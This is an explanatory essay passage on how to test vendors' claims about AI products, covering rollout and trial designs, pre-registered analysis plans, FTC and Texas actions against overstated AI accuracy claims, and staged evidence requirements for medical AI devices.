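The fleet drives 25 million miles a year, enough to confirm a 73% reduction within a year. Confirming a 20% reduction would take 14 years, or one year with 14 such fleets. Larger claimed effects therefore need less data to test, and a seller with thousands of customers can't easily cite cost as the reason it hasn't run a trial.

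Any such test needs records from before the system was deployed. Srivastava and Sah warn that most organisations deploy AI without collecting the data needed for a comparison, and that by the time someone asks whether the system helped, the evidence can no longer be recovered.

A staggered rollout often adds little expense, because few organisations can install a system everywhere at once. A company with 40 depots might fit cameras at ten each quarter and draw lots for the order. For the first nine months, it can compare depots that have the cameras with depots still waiting. The main drawback is that managers can't send the first cameras to the most dangerous depots. The design fails if keen managers get cameras before their turn, and it can't support a claim about 30 months, because no depots are left for comparison once the last ones get their cameras. If the benefit grows over time, comparing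 newly fitted depots with those fitted earlier, whose crash rates are still falling, makes the cameras look less useful than they are.

For a longer comparison, the company could randomly choose 20 depots to get the cameras and leave the others without them for two years. Assigning whole depots also stops drivers with cameras from passing on their new habits to the comparison group. But drivers at one depot share managers and roads, so each extra driver adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample by

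1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people per site and ρ is how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 25 drivers per depot and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, so 500 drivers tell the company about as much as 227 assigned one by one. With only a few sites, the two groups may also start out unequal.

Both designs need people who are willing to go without the system, and METR lost much of its comparison group when developers would not give up AI. Researchers can ask participants to list all their tasks before random assignment, so that they can't hold back the ones they want AI for. Paying participants more to accept either assignment also helps, but it makes the study more expensive. If they still refuse, researchers can randomly assign them an old or a new version of the system. This shows what the upgrade adds, which may be enough for a buyer who is only deciding whether to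 upgrade, but it doesn't show what AI adds compared with no AI.

If an organisation assigns sites at random and runs both groups at the same time, the comparison stays fair when the system is updated during the study, although the result is an average over several versions. In a staggered rollout, later sites start with a newer model, so analysts may mistake an improvement in the model for a difference between sites. Freezing the version solves this, but users must do without improvements, and the result may soon be out of date. For software that changes every few months, it usually makes more sense to allow updates, record the version in use each day, and maintain a small comparison group.

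In a registered analysis plan, which takes a few days' work, researchers publish the main outcome, the comparison and the rules for excluding data before they see any results. Without one, a team that measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless product has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one "significant" result to advertise. Samsara could have used such a plan to show that it chose 30 months and 175 vehicles before looking at the data. Registration doesn't help much if the plan is vague or nobody checks the final paper against it, and it can't fix a bad comparison.

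Companies could also share exposure data (how much their systems are used), which they often already collect for billing. Monthly totals by area and product version would let outsiders calculate event rates without seeing individual customers' data. The drawback is mainly commercial, since rivals could work out how fast a company is growing. As with the missing robotaxi mileage, companies with good records are more likely to share voluntarily. Rates also can't be compared if each company defines an event differently, so a common definition of a crash matters as much as the mileage data.

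### What advertising law demands

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises first and looks for evidence later breaks this rule even if the claim turns out to be true. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that mentions tests to support a claim must have those tests.

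The FTC used this rule against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained the underlying model for academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence.

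In another case, Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools, claiming that they detected weapons, ignored harmless objects and cut labour costs. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a school stabbing, and that they set off alarms for harmless items such as laptops. Under a settlement announced in November 2024, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

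These orders normally last for years, but the FTC can withdraw them. In December 2025, citing the administration's AI policy, it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. That case was about helping users deceive others, so it doesn't weaken the rule on evidence. A bigger limitation of the rule is that companies don't have to publish their evidence or show it to buyers who ask, although the FTC can demand it.

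State law can fill some of the gap. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

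In September 2024, Pieces settled without paying a penalty and denied wrongdoing. It agreed that if it advertises such measures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to support them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The agreement was written to last five years.

Proving a rate that low takes a lot of expert review. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, and the result would be evidence that the summaries are accurate, but not that they benefit patients.

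### Evidence in stages for medical AI

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a plan for gathering evidence in stages, proposed by the researchers who found only three AI devices with patient-outcome trials. Before clearance, a company would test its device on existing records from varied groups of patients and report who those patients were. Around the time of clearance, it would study at least 500 patients in ordinary care. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients, measuring health outcomes and deciding in advance which subgroups to analyse.

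The 500-patient study would show whether staff can use the device and give a rough check of whether its accuracy holds up. If 50 of the 500 have the disease and the device catches 45, its true detection rate could be from about 79% to 96%. Even a study this size would be a big change, since nearly three-quarters of the trials the researchers found had fewer than 500 patients.

Whether 2,000 patients is enough depends on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients normally die, a trial with 1,000 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI halved deaths. Rarer outcomes, such as the treatment failures in the Kenyan clinics, need far larger trials. A regulator would do better to require enough patients to detect a worthwhile benefit than to fix one number for every device.

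As a more immediate step, the researchers propose that the FDA require companies to register trials of moderate- and high-risk devices in advance. Registration is cheap and would make unfavourable results harder to hide. Only 12 of the 34 devices with registered trials have results posted on the public register, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026).

Hospitals could act sooner than regulators. epocrates reports that the researchers suggest an AI formulary, modelled on a hospital's list of approved drugs, with staff who check each tool against local standards and keep monitoring it. AuntMinnie suggests asking sellers what a trial's registration number and main outcome were, whether its patients resemble the hospital's own, and who was excluded. Exclusions often matter because a third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular ones left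 out pregnant women, who may still come to the emergency department.

Journals can help by enforcing CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. It adds 14 items, which require researchers to state which version of the AI they tested, how they selected input data and handled poor-quality data, how people used the AI's output, and what errors it made. A hospital can then tell whether the trial tested the product it would be buying.

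Following the checklist takes researchers some hours of writing, and even a full description can't fix a bad comparison. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials of medical AI and found that the typical trial report included 90% of the relevant items. But many left out the algorithm version, and only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required the checklist.

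### What small companies can afford

Demands for evidence can favour large firms. A $2 million trial costs $2,000 per customer for a company that sells to 1,000 hospitals, and $100,000 per customer for one that sells to 20. A start-up may also run out of money before the results arrive. A 2,000-patient trial for every device would slow some innovation, although the researchers who proposed the staged plan told AuntMinnie that "none of this is a call to slow innovation".

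But weak rules also favour large firms. When nobody can tell which product works, buyers tend to choose familiar names, and a small company with a better product has no way to prove it. Independent tests on shared data, like those that compared eye-screening systems, can provide that proof. If a health service pays for the test and names the products in the results, a small company needs to supply only its software.

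The amount of evidence required should also depend on what could go wrong. Srivastava and Sah suggest setting a confidence threshold before each decision, high where people could get hurt and lower where little is at stake. They leave the thresholds to the organisation. For a tool that drafts meeting notes, it might be enough to assign the first licences at random and look at a month of records. A sepsis alert needs a trial that follows patients. Products like dashcams fall between the two, and a buyer can test them at some sites and cancel the contract if nothing improves.

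Regulators and health services can also allow use for a limited time while evidence is gathered. In January 2025 NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, recommended four AI products that help staff spot broken bones on X-rays, on condition that hospitals gathered more evidence as they used them. This arrangement lets small companies earn money during the study, but it works only if someone checks the results and withdraws products that fail. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has allowed early sales based on surrogate outcomes since 1992, and companies often finished the follow-up trials late. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that such a trial be under way before it approves the drug.

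The cheapest reform is for sellers to claim less. Samsara could say that crash rates were 37% lower among its larger customers at 30 months than in the first month, that the two rates may come from different companies, and that it had no comparison group. The only cost to Samsara would be some lost sales.
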